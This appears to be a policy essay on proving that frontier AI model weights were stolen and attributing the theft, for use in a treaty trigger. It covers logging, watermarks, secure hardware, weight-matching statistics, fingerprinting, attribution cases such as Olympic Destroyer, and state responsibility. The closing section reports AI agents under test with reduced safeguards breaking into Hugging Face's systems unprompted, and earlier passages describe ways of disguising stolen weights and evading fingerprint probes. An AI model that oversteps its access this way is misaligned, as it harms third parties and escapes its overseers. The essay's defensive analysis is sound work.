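They had more success with a watermark, a mark that the custodian puts into the weights to recognize copies later. Theirs held 128 bits recording the time and the data centre or server of origin. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it in full after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. A watermark does not prevent theft, but if a copy turns up, investigators could use the mark to work out which server's logs to search, and for which dates. The researchers did not try to remove the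 watermark. Repairing their compressed models took between 50 million and a billion tokens of training, far more than they tested the watermark against, so it might not survive the attack described in the same paper.

### Evidence that an outsider can check

So far an outside examiner would have to trust that the custodian's records are the original ones. Tamper-evident logging removes much of that need. It relies on a hash, a short number computed from a piece of data in such a way that any change to the data almost certainly changes the number. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the previous hash:

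h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

Altering entry 500 therefore changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain, so the custodian also has to deposit the latest hash with outsiders, perhaps every hour. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents. After an alleged theft, the examiner recomputes the chain from the log the custodian hands over and compares the result with the deposited hashes. If they match, nobody has changed or removed an entry since its hash was deposited.

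This protects an entry only once the next deposit is made, and it cannot show that the entry was true to begin with. The record of Ding's badge, for example, was genuine and unaltered, but it was wrong. A chain of hashes also cannot reveal events that the system never logged. However, if the system writes an entry every minute even when nothing happens, an interruption leaves a visible gap. Mandiant recommends sending logs to a central store immediately and raising an alert when they stop arriving.

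Hardware custody goes further by having the equipment itself restrict what anyone can do with the weights. *AI Security Priorities* lists two forms of it among the ten most important projects in AI security. One is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside itself. Before the processor receives the decryption key, it signs a statement of which software it is running. An outsider can check that signature against the chip maker's to verify which machines received the key and what they were running, without seeing the weights. The check is reliable only if the chip is secure, and researchers have broken the protections of several such processors. A foreign government may also hesitate to rely on an American manufacturer's signature.

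The other form of custody is a secure weight module, a sealed device that would hold the weights and release only the model's answers. Nobody has built one to the agenda's standard. Inspectors could count the modules, examine the seals and measure how fast each one can send data. If the hardware physically cannot send more than 100 gigabytes a day, the transfer formula holds whatever an intruder does to the software, and a custodian could sometimes prove that no theft occurred. A copy compressed 16-fold would take 2.5 days to send at that rate, so it cannot have left a module that was connected for only two days, provided that the intruder could not reach any other modules. Developers constantly copy and change the weights during training, so both forms of custody suit finished models better.

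### A scale from suspected access to confirmed loss

An examiner could grade a case by what the evidence has established so far. Later evidence can raise the grade or lower it, for instance by showing that an unexplained transfer was a backup.

| Grade | Finding | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspected access | Someone may have reached the weights without permission, but an innocent cause is still plausible | An opened decoy, or an unexplained key release |
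| 2. Confirmed access | An unauthorized person or program could read the weights | Access and key records from separate systems agree, and maintenance does not explain them |
| 3. Confirmed copying | Someone made an unauthorized copy, which may still be on the custodian's systems | Pieces of the weight file in a disk image, with no engineer to account for them |
| 4. Probable loss | A usable copy very likely left | Confirmed copying, plus outbound data that could hold a compressed copy and matches no legitimate transfer |
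| 5. Confirmed loss | A usable copy is outside the custodian's control | A matching copy found outside, or a complete record of the weights leaving |

For grade 4, the examiner should search the traffic records for the compressed size, because a search for 4 terabytes would miss a transfer of 250 gigabytes. On this scale, the case of Ding's files would have reached grade 4 when Google searched its old logs at the end of December 2023, and grade 5 about two weeks later, when the FBI opened the personal accounts.

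A clause that required grade 5 evidence might never take effect against a spy service that keeps its copy hidden. Grade 4 evidence could support a high-confidence finding if the logs were tamper-evident and the examiner worked directly from them rather than from the custodian's summary.

The clause needs a separate rule for missing logs. The examiner could grade the case as high as the remaining evidence supports and add a formal finding that loss cannot be ruled out. That finding could also require the custodian to do something modest, such as give the examiner access to its systems within a day. Counting missing logs as a confirmed loss could let one wiped server trigger an international emergency, but counting them as no loss would reward intruders for destroying evidence and custodians for failing to keep it.

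## Matching a suspect model to the stolen one

How examiners can show that a suspect model is a copy depends on whether they have its weights or can only send it questions. If the thief runs the copy in private, examiners have nothing to test.

### Comparing two sets of weights

The simplest test compares the hashes of the two weight files. If they match, the files are almost certainly identical. A mismatch proves very little, because changing a single weight changes the hash.

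Examiners can instead compare the weights directly. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in exact proportion and usually close to 0 when two weight files are unrelated. Ordinary compression barely affects it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared the open model Mistral-7B with a copy compressed to less than a third of its size and found a similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

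A thief can defeat this comparison by reordering the model's neurons. A model's layers contain thousands of neurons, each with its own row of weights. If the thief changes their order and rearranges the connections to match, the model gives the same answers as before, but a number-by-number comparison pairs each neuron with an unrelated one and shows no resemblance. *FNF* (2026) describes a similar disguise, in which the thief rescales the weights without changing the answers. The thief can also disguise the model by training it further, which is more expensive and shifts the weights themselves.

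### Testing whether two models are independent

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this problem. Training starts from random numbers, and the null hypothesis is that the two models started from separate sets of them. Examiners would reject this assumption if the evidence against it were strong. A copy that somebody has trained further shares its starting point with the original. Two models trained from separate starts count as independent even if they were trained on the same data, and a distilled model also counts as independent of the original.

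The test takes one layer at a time. It pairs each neuron in the first model with one in the second, so that the paired rows of weights are as similar as possible overall. If the second model descends from the first, neuron 1 usually pairs with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the pairing follows the original order:

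r = 1 − 6 × Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of neurons and π(i) is the neuron paired with neuron i. A perfect match gives r = 1, and a random shuffle gives a value near 0.

The p-value is the probability that two independent models would score at least this high. With only ten neurons, a random shuffle would come out in perfect order about once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of neurons. The test combines the p-values from all the layers into one. The result is exact whatever data the models learned from, as long as the custodian's training treated all neurons alike, as ordinary methods do. The test requires no assumption about how the accused trained the suspect model, so the custodian does not have to rely on the accused's account of it.

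Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and four of its descendants, they were below 2.2 × 10^-308, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. The p-value for Llama 2 and the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, was 0.60.

One of those descendants, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5 percent of the amount Meta used for Llama 2. A thief who retrained a stolen frontier model on that scale would lose much of the saving that made the theft worthwhile, and the test would probably still detect the connection.

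This version of the test fails if the thief shuffles the neurons afterwards, but a second version still works. Each neuron in these models has two rows of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and anyone who moves one must apparently move the other to keep the model working. The second version pairs the two models' neurons twice, once by their gate responses to sample text and once by their up responses, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related.

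Zhu and colleagues could not prove that the second version's p-values are exact. But the p-values for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be, while every related pair had a p-value of 2.2 × 10^-308 or less. The second version also detected a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 main blocks of neurons with a newly trained one. To check for false matches, they trained two models on the same data by the same method from different random starts, and the tests found no clear relationship.

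### How far to trust a match, or the lack of one

Other research suggests that disguising a copy without ruining it is hard. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, added random noise to part of a small Qwen model, with the noise on the same scale as the weights it altered. The model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50.4 percent to 27.1, close to guessing, but their measure of descent stayed at 99.8 percent of its maximum. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), versions of the older GPT-2 scored 0.999 out of 1 for descent after compression to 8 or 6 bits per weight, 0.980 after light retraining, and 0.937 on average after the removal of 30 to 70 percent of the weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports scores of at least 0.999 for a Qwen model compressed to 4 bits.

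None of these experiments included a copy compressed as heavily as Brown and colleagues' copies, to little more than 1 bit per weight, and then repaired. Zhang and Goldstein also acknowledge that some combinations of disguises might escape their method. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a suspect model was not copied. For example, the developers of SOLAR-10.7B openly built it by stacking layers copied from Mistral-7B, but Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match because the two models have different numbers of layers. Zhang and Goldstein did identify exactly which layers had been copied.

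If a plain comparison finds no match but a test unaffected by reordering finds a strong one, the weights have been rearranged. This may be a deliberate disguise, but Bin Adil and Aamir found that a popular file converter also reorders some rows, so examiners should rule out an innocent cause.

For an emergency trigger, false matches are more dangerous than missed matches. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, but a method that wrongly matched almost 3 percent of such pairs would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing that result. Some measures can also be manipulated. *SELF* (2025) describes how an accuser could choose the inputs to one published test so that two unrelated models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B, appeared closely related. The examiner, not the accuser, should therefore choose the test and its inputs.

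### Miqu: certain descent without theft

In January 2024, a customer's employee leaked an old Mistral model, which appeared on 4chan as Miqu-1-70B. It equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most early tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Users speculated that Mistral had made it, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed the leak. He described the copy as "quantised (and watermarked)", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*, and added that Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2.

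Zhu and colleagues later compared Miqu with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and again got a p-value below 2.2 × 10^-308. Two control models of the same design had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The match supports Mensch's account of where Miqu came from and is about as certain as statistics can provide. Yet nobody had stolen anything from Meta, which had published Llama 2 for others to build on. The test could not detect the leak of Mistral's own version, because Mistral had not published the original for outsiders to compare with Miqu. The matter was settled only by Mensch's admission.

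The holder of a genuine copy may also have obtained it innocently, under a licence or by downloading weights that somebody else stole and posted. Zhu and colleagues' test cannot tell whether one model was derived from the other or both came from a third, so the models of two companies that started from the same public model will match. A match can show that a copy is outside the custodian's control, but examiners need other evidence to establish how it got there.

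### Pangu: a high score and no verdict

On 4 July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), compared models using a simple statistic, the standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of weights varies. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, tables of weights that control which earlier words the model draws on. The group calculated the standard deviation of each matrix and plotted it layer by layer. It then rescaled the curves and measured how closely one model's curves followed another's.

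The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" the Alibaba model, converting it into a larger model made up of many specialized parts and training it further.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). Zhangxinyue (2025) reported in TMTPost that critics had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had used open-source code as the licences allow. Reusing code is different from reusing weights. Tech Edition (2025) reported that a self-described Huawei employee then posted further allegations.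 The Decoder noted that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub.

The technical evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Each curve has only one point per layer, so each correlation compares a few dozen numbers derived from billions of weights. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the curves reflect a model's design as well as its training history. They also found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family and attributed the spread to natural variation among models that share methods. This makes 0.927 less remarkable. The paper is careless in places, giving Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens on one page and 15 trillion on another, and the researchers speculate freely about Huawei's motives.

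The method classified 99.6 percent of cases correctly in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison on a standard set of models. They listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin", which still seems a fair description. Bin Adil and Aamir observe that people argued for days over a score of 0.927 until somebody compared it with the scores of unrelated models, and that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. This case was unusually easy to examine because both companies had published their weights. In a dispute over a stolen frontier model, outsiders might have access to neither model's weights.

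A South Korean dispute in January 2026 ended within two days. The head of Sionic AI claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, citing a 96.8 percent similarity in one type of parameter, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The next day, Upstage's chief executive presented training logs and checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) to about 70 industry and government officials, as Digital Today reported. Sionic AI explained its mistake in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. These parameters are mostly positive in many models, so their cosine similarity is high even when their values vary independently. Comparing other pairs of models at the start would have exposed the problem.

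### When examiners can only ask questions

If the suspect model is available only through a website or a programming interface, examiners can see its answers but not its weights. Similar answers are poor evidence that one model was copied from another. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs were closer to those of the original Llama, an unrelated model, than to those of CodeLlama, which is descended from Llama 2. Zhang and Goldstein cite evidence that models of different origin often answer open-ended questions almost identically. Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, can also make their answers similar.

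Before any theft, a custodian can plant a fingerprint by training its model to give unusual answers to secret questions, then later ask a suspect model the same questions. Sometimes the training data provides a fingerprint by chance. In 2024, investigators showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, by testing whether it could read the same rare ancient Chinese inscriptions, which it could.

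A good planted answer is plausible enough to escape notice but unlikely to come from another model. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a scheme in which the model answers "Deutsch", for example, when asked for the official language of Germany. The custodian picks each answer at random from k candidates. If the choice stays secret, an unrelated model gives the expected answer with a probability of at most 1/k. The paper reports planting 24,576 question-and-answer pairs in a single model, Llama-3.1-8B.

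*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) uses a hash to choose each answer from a list of 256, so that the custodian cannot choose it freely. The hash covers all the questions together, so changing one question changes every expected answer. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) rebuilt this method with ten questions, training the model on 192 variations of each, and kept the original rule that two matches count as detection. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 256 chance of matching each answer, it passes this test about once in 1,500 times. That error rate might be acceptable in a licensing dispute, but it is too high for triggering an international emergency, particularly if examiners screen hundreds of models.

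Published detection rates are high, though they come from different tests and are hard to compare:

- *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses specially constructed prompts to bring out a model's existing word preferences, so the custodian does not have to plant anything. It detected 95.6 percent of derived models, and a few hundred prompts were enough.
- *iSeal* (2025), which encrypts its fingerprints, reports that verification can succeed 100 percent of the time. Its developers tested it after retraining on Alpaca, a small public set of instructions, and against three guessed keys.
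- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on models remembering best what they saw last in training. If the probabilities that a suspect assigns to training passages follow the custodian's secret training order, the suspect very likely descends from that training run. Across more than 40 retrained models, the p-value was on the order of 10^-8 or less in all but six.

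There is much less evidence that planted fingerprints survive retraining than there is for weight comparison. The Alpaca dataset is tiny compared with the 750 billion tokens of retraining that failed to hide Llemma's origin, and a state with large data centres could retrain far more heavily. A thief can also watch for the questions used to check for a fingerprint. Early fingerprints used random strings, which a filter can easily catch. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) proposes a stealthier design and a strict standard. It counts a fingerprint as unreliable in a given setting if it fails even one of five independent attempts.

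A different kind of test checks whether two interfaces serve the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) collects samples of answers from both and calculates whether they could plausibly come from one source. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers and found that some gave answers that differed from the official model's, but it warned that passing does not prove a reseller is honest. The test is so sensitive to small changes that light retraining could make a stolen copy fail, so it helps a theft investigation most when the thief has put an unaltered copy online.

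### Ten secret prompts

Suppose a custodian has ten secret prompts, and an unrelated model gives the expected answer to each once in 1,000 times. If the prompts are independent, the probability of eight or more matches by chance is

P = 45 × 0.001^8 × 0.999^2 + 10 × 0.001^9 × 0.999 + 0.001^10 ≈ 4.5 × 10^-23

or about 4.5 in 10^23. The 45 is the number of ways to choose which eight prompts match. Eight is a stricter pass mark than coincidence requires, and it could let a real copy escape. The last column below assumes that each planted answer has a 70 percent chance of surviving the thief's retraining, independently of the others.

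| Matches required | Chance that an unrelated model passes | Chance of detecting a retrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 2.1 in 10 billion | 99% |
| 6 | 2.1 in 10^16 | 85% |
| 8 | 4.5 in 10^23 | 38% |

Four matches would be a sensible requirement on these assumptions, and using more prompts would improve both columns.

The tiny probabilities assume that matches are independent, which may not be true. Prompts with a common theme may all lead an unrelated model to the same odd answer. The custodian's list may also leak and end up in the other model's training data. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, a model with no stolen weights could pass with about the same probability, which is roughly 2 × 10^18 times the figure calculated for eight matches. A distilled model might also pick up some planted answers. Examiners can test whether common themes cause matches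 by giving the prompts to several hundred unrelated models and counting how often matches occur together. They have to judge the risk of a leak separately, based on how the custodian stored the list and who could read it.

### When the thief keeps the copy private

A spy service has little reason to offer a stolen model to the public. It can run the copy in its own data centre to search for software flaws or sort intercepted messages, and examiners will not be able to prompt it. *Blackbox Model Provenance* also covers tests that need only text the suspect model has generated, but the thief may release no text, or release it without anything linking it to a particular model.

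An intelligence agency might obtain a copy of the suspect weights, or a description from somebody inside the programme. Its government could secretly compare the weights with the stolen model and become quite certain that they match, but showing the evidence to other states might expose the source. The government would then have to rely on the custodian's own records to convince them.

### What to deposit in advance

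The accused will suspect, with some reason, that the custodian fabricated the match. A descent test does not show which model came first, so a dishonest custodian could take a rival's published model, retrain it a little and present the result as the stolen original. It could also invent "secret" prompts after seeing the rival's answers. Even Chain & Hash would not prevent this if two matches were enough, because the custodian could try about 1,500 sets of questions until the hash happened to produce two answers that the rival's model already gives.

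*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) proposes a timestamped commitment made before the suspect model exists. As with tamper-evident logs, the custodian can deposit hashes and reveal the entries only after an alleged theft. The custodian should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, so that nobody can recover short answers by guessing.

| Deposit | Objection it answers |
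|---|---|
| Hashes of each registered version and of checkpoints from its training | The custodian built its "original" from the accused's model |
| Hashes of the prompts, expected answers, number of attempts and pass mark | The custodian chose the prompts after seeing the answers |
| A hash of the training order, if the custodian plans to use it as evidence | The custodian rearranged the order to fit |
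| The chosen weight test, its threshold and its scores on unrelated models | The custodian tried tests until one gave a match |
| A confidential list of parent models, licensees and other lawful copies | The likeness has an innocent source |

The custodian should lodge these with several bodies, including at least one that the likely accused trusts. It should also divide the prompts into separately sealed batches, because a thief can train the model to stop giving the expected answers once a batch is public. A set of 1,000 pairs would provide 100 batches of ten. The custodian should store the prompts well away from the weights, or one intruder may take both.

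Comparing weights requires more cooperation. An examiner could load both models on an isolated machine with technicians from each side present, confirm that the custodian's file matches its deposited hash, run the agreed test and release only the result. The accused should be free to submit its own dated checkpoints, as Upstage did, because a complete training history starting from random numbers is strong evidence of independent work. An accused state has little reason to agree to this once a dispute has begun, so the parties need to commit to the procedure when they sign.

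## Working out who did it

Attribution means identifying who carried out an intrusion and, where relevant, which state is responsible. It mostly requires evidence beyond a match between a suspect copy and the stolen weights, because a match does not show who took the weights.

Suppose a custodian's traffic records show 250 gigabytes going to a rented server in Rotterdam for no legitimate reason. Investigators may identify that machine within hours. They then have to find out who operated it, which organisation that person worked for, and whether a state directed the organisation. An investigation can stall at any of these steps. The Dutch address is weak evidence of the thief's nationality, because anyone with a credit card, even a stolen one, can rent a server there.

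### The evidence for each layer

| Layer | Useful evidence | How much a government can usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Internet addresses, log entries, files left on servers | Most of it, though the intruder will then abandon those machines |
| Operator | Reused account names, language, working hours, coding habits | Much of it, unless it came from spying on the operator |
| Organisation | Malware and servers shared with earlier operations, choice of targets, informants | The technical overlaps, but rarely the informants |
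| State | Intercepted orders, payments, human sources inside the government | Often only the conclusion |

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide the investigation by task. Technicians work out how the intruder got in, analysts work out what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker fits, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, contrary to the common view that a case is either solved or unsolved, and say that uncertainty usually grows as the questions move from the technical to the political. More technical detail does not necessarily help, because investigators may learn from logs how somebody copied a file but not who paid for the operation.

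An investigation can begin with a human source instead of technical evidence. An informant in a foreign laboratory might report a stolen model before the custodian has noticed anything, and technicians would then know what to look for. Investigators also differ in the range of sources they can draw on, which Rid and Buchanan call aperture. A security company may see only the victim's network, while an intelligence agency may also be reading the suspect's messages, so the two can reach different conclusions in good faith about the same intrusion.

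The effort put into an investigation often depends on the visible damage, and a theft of weights may cause none. A treaty could correct for this by requiring a full investigation of any probable loss of weights.

Most of the publishable evidence is circumstantial. Two groups may share malware because both copied it from a public source, and an intruder may be using a server that belongs to another victim. An intruder's working hours can suggest a time zone, but China shares its time zone with Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. Intercepted orders and human sources are better evidence of state direction, but Talos, Cisco's security research group, points out that the organisations that have such evidence may be the least willing to share it.

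### What "high confidence" means

In January 2017, the US intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election that defined their confidence levels. High confidence generally meant that a judgement rested on high-quality information from multiple sources. Moderate confidence meant the information was plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level. Low confidence meant the information was scant, fragmented or of doubtful credibility. The agencies added that even a high-confidence judgement might be wrong.

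In a joint assessment, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all judged with high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign. They also agreed that the Russian government had aspired to help Donald Trump's chances of election, but the CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgment and the NSA only moderate confidence. The agencies therefore differed in confidence about motive, where Rid and Buchanan would expect the most uncertainty.

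A treaty that requires "high confidence" needs to specify whose confidence counts and which claim it applies to. Examiners could grade their confidence in each claim separately. For example, they might have high confidence that the weights reached the Rotterdam server, moderate confidence that a particular group controlled it, and low confidence that a government directed the group. A single overall grade would make it easier for the accuser to cite the high confidence about the server as if it also applied to the government's role.

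### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, a cyberattack disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It reportedly knocked the Games' website offline, so people could not print their tickets, and the wireless network failed for reporters at the ceremony. The malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, deleted data on thousands of computers.

Researchers soon had too many suspects. Talos reviewed the similarities that it and others had found:

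- The malware looked for a file called evtchk.txt. Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, had used the name evtchk.bat in an attack on a bank in Bangladesh. Both programs also wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files.
- It shared 18.5 percent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a group linked to China, but that tool was itself based on Mimikatz, a program anyone can download.
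- One function for generating encryption keys had previously appeared only in malware from APT10, another group linked to China.
- It stole passwords and spread through networks in some of the same ways as NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017 that the US and British governments blamed on the Russian military.

The details of the Lazarus attack were already public, so anyone could have imitated them. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (14 February 2018) warned that such a mixture of clues might be a false flag, meaning evidence planted to make an operation look like someone else's.

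The most convincing clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's software for building programs adds a hidden block of data, called a Rich header, that lists the tools used and the number of components each one produced. On 13 February researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that the header in the file-wiping part of Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in Lazarus malware. In a passage quoted by Security Affairs, Kaspersky called this a "100% match" with Lazarus and said there was no overlap with any other file it knew of.

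Kaspersky's researchers then checked the header against the program it was supposed to describe. According to the header, the program had been built mainly with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from 1998. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and its start-up code could have come only from Visual Studio 2010. Kaspersky explained on its blog, Securelist, that the attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus file.

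The researchers also found a second version of the wiper, whose header matched its contents. Its timestamp was 10:42 GMT on the day of the attack, about an hour and forty minutes after the malware hit hotels in Pyeongchang. Someone uploaded it to a malware-checking service from France three hours later. This version lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting a computer down. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had made it in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header. Timestamps can be forged, but the mismatch in the first file is strong evidence even without the timestamp.

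Kaspersky's accounts of its early thinking differ. Securelist describes the match as suspicious from the start, while a Kaspersky press release says the researchers' preliminary conclusion was that Lazarus was responsible. By March, Kaspersky's Igor Soumenkov was telling a conference that the company had "100% confidence this is not Lazarus Group," as quoted in Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*.

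Exposing the forgery made it much less likely that North Korea was responsible, but it did not identify the attacker. US officials had already told the Washington Post in February, anonymously and without publishing their evidence, that Russian military spies had done it. The formal accusations came in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced the indictment of six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for operations that included the Olympic attack. Fry and Rebo's *Summary* (2020) identifies their unit as 74455. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assessed "with high confidence" that a GRU centre had carried out the attacks, according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*. The accusers could also point to a motive, since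 Olympic officials had barred Russia from competing under its own flag because of doping.

The forged header shows why a unique match can still be weak evidence. Investigators can estimate how much a clue should change their minds with Bayes' rule:

odds after the clue = odds before × P(clue if the suspect did it) / P(clue if someone else did it)

The chance that another attacker forged the header matters far more than the chance that it appeared by coincidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators initially think there is a 20 percent chance that Lazarus is responsible, or odds of 1 to 4, and that the header would appear 90 percent of the time if Lazarus were responsible. If it could appear in someone else's malware only by coincidence, say once in a million cases, the odds rise to 225,000 to 1. If there is a 5 percent chance that another attacker would plant it, the odds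 rise to only 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82 percent.

If a treaty had required only a strong technical match, examiners could have blamed North Korea on 13 February. Before naming anyone, examiners should have a separate team try to show how somebody could have forged the main evidence. The best clues are hard to fake, or unknown to anyone outside the investigation.

### When a state answers for a hacker

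Even if investigators know who the hacker is, a government may not be legally responsible. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat many of these articles as established law, although they are not a treaty. Under them, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it under international law and that breaches one of its international obligations.

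Article 4 covers state organs, which include armies and intelligence services. If GRU officers steal weights in their official role, Russia has stolen them, even if the officers exceeded their orders (Article 7). Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, such as a contractor hired to take a particular model. Under Article 11, a theft by a patriotic amateur acting alone counts as the state's only if the government later acknowledges the theft and adopts it as its own.

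The most contested part is how much control Article 8 requires. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and equipping the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. Responsibility would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 a UN criminal tribunal used a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre applied existing law to cyber operations, also uses the effective control test, but it does not bind governments.

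Under this test, a state that funds a hacking group and welcomes its results may not be responsible for a particular theft. In September 2026, the three US agencies alleged only that the Chinese state was aware of the distillation campaigns. Awareness is an even weaker link and would not by itself make the campaigns acts of that state. A government that knowingly lets others use its territory to harm another state may breach a separate duty, but governments disagree about how that duty applies online.

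The word "breach" also poses a problem. According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the way a state carries it out may do so. A government could therefore admit taking the weights and still deny having broken any rule. Drafters can prevent this by making the theft a breach of the treaty. They could also forbid governments from knowingly receiving stolen weights, because a state that buys a copy from criminals may have had no part in the theft.

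International law requires little public evidence to accuse a state. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated". They added that an attack's apparent origin in a country's territory or networks may not be enough to attribute it to that country. A second group repeated both points in 2021. Neither report specifies how much evidence is enough or who must see it. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that a state has no legal duty to publish the evidence behind an attribution, and *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also finds no such duty.

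The standard of proof is unsettled too. The International Court of Justice has demanded "fully conclusive" evidence for charges as grave as genocide, but has set no single standard for lesser ones. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* expects governments deciding how to respond to act as a reasonable state would in the same circumstances. The commission's commentary warns that a state that retaliates on its own assessment may itself be in the wrong if that assessment is mistaken. The parties to a trigger would therefore have to write their own standard. It could require a majority of a standing panel to find, with high confidence, that a state organ took the weights or that a state directed whoever did. The panel could examine secret evidence in private and publish the grade for each layer. An accused state would have a reasonable complaint if it could not answer that evidence, so the panel should at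 least give it a summary and time to reply.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its internal systems. An agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands and using other software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the timeline in hours rather than the usual days. The company still did not know which model had driven the attack, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open one that anybody could run.

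On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the models had searched for the answers to the test rather than for anyone's weights.

The exact dates depend on which part of the intrusion one counts. A later Hugging Face timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including activity on an outside system that the agents used as a base. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own production systems to 11 to 13 July, in a technical report published in August. That report also explains how the two companies recognised that they were investigating the same incident:

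| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

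On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. It also reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had identified. The server's name was a clue to the source, but someone could have planted it, or the server could have belonged to another victim. The link became convincing once the two companies could compare their records.

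The case fits badly into the usual layers of attribution. Investigators could identify machines and eventually an organisation, but the operator was a group of AI agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". No state was involved, but if OpenAI had stayed silent, outsiders might have read four days of sophisticated activity as a government operation. Schneier suggested that the incident would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Under Article 8, an accident at a Chinese company would no more be an act of the Chinese state than this one was an act of the American state, but it would be difficult to persuade Washington of that within a week.

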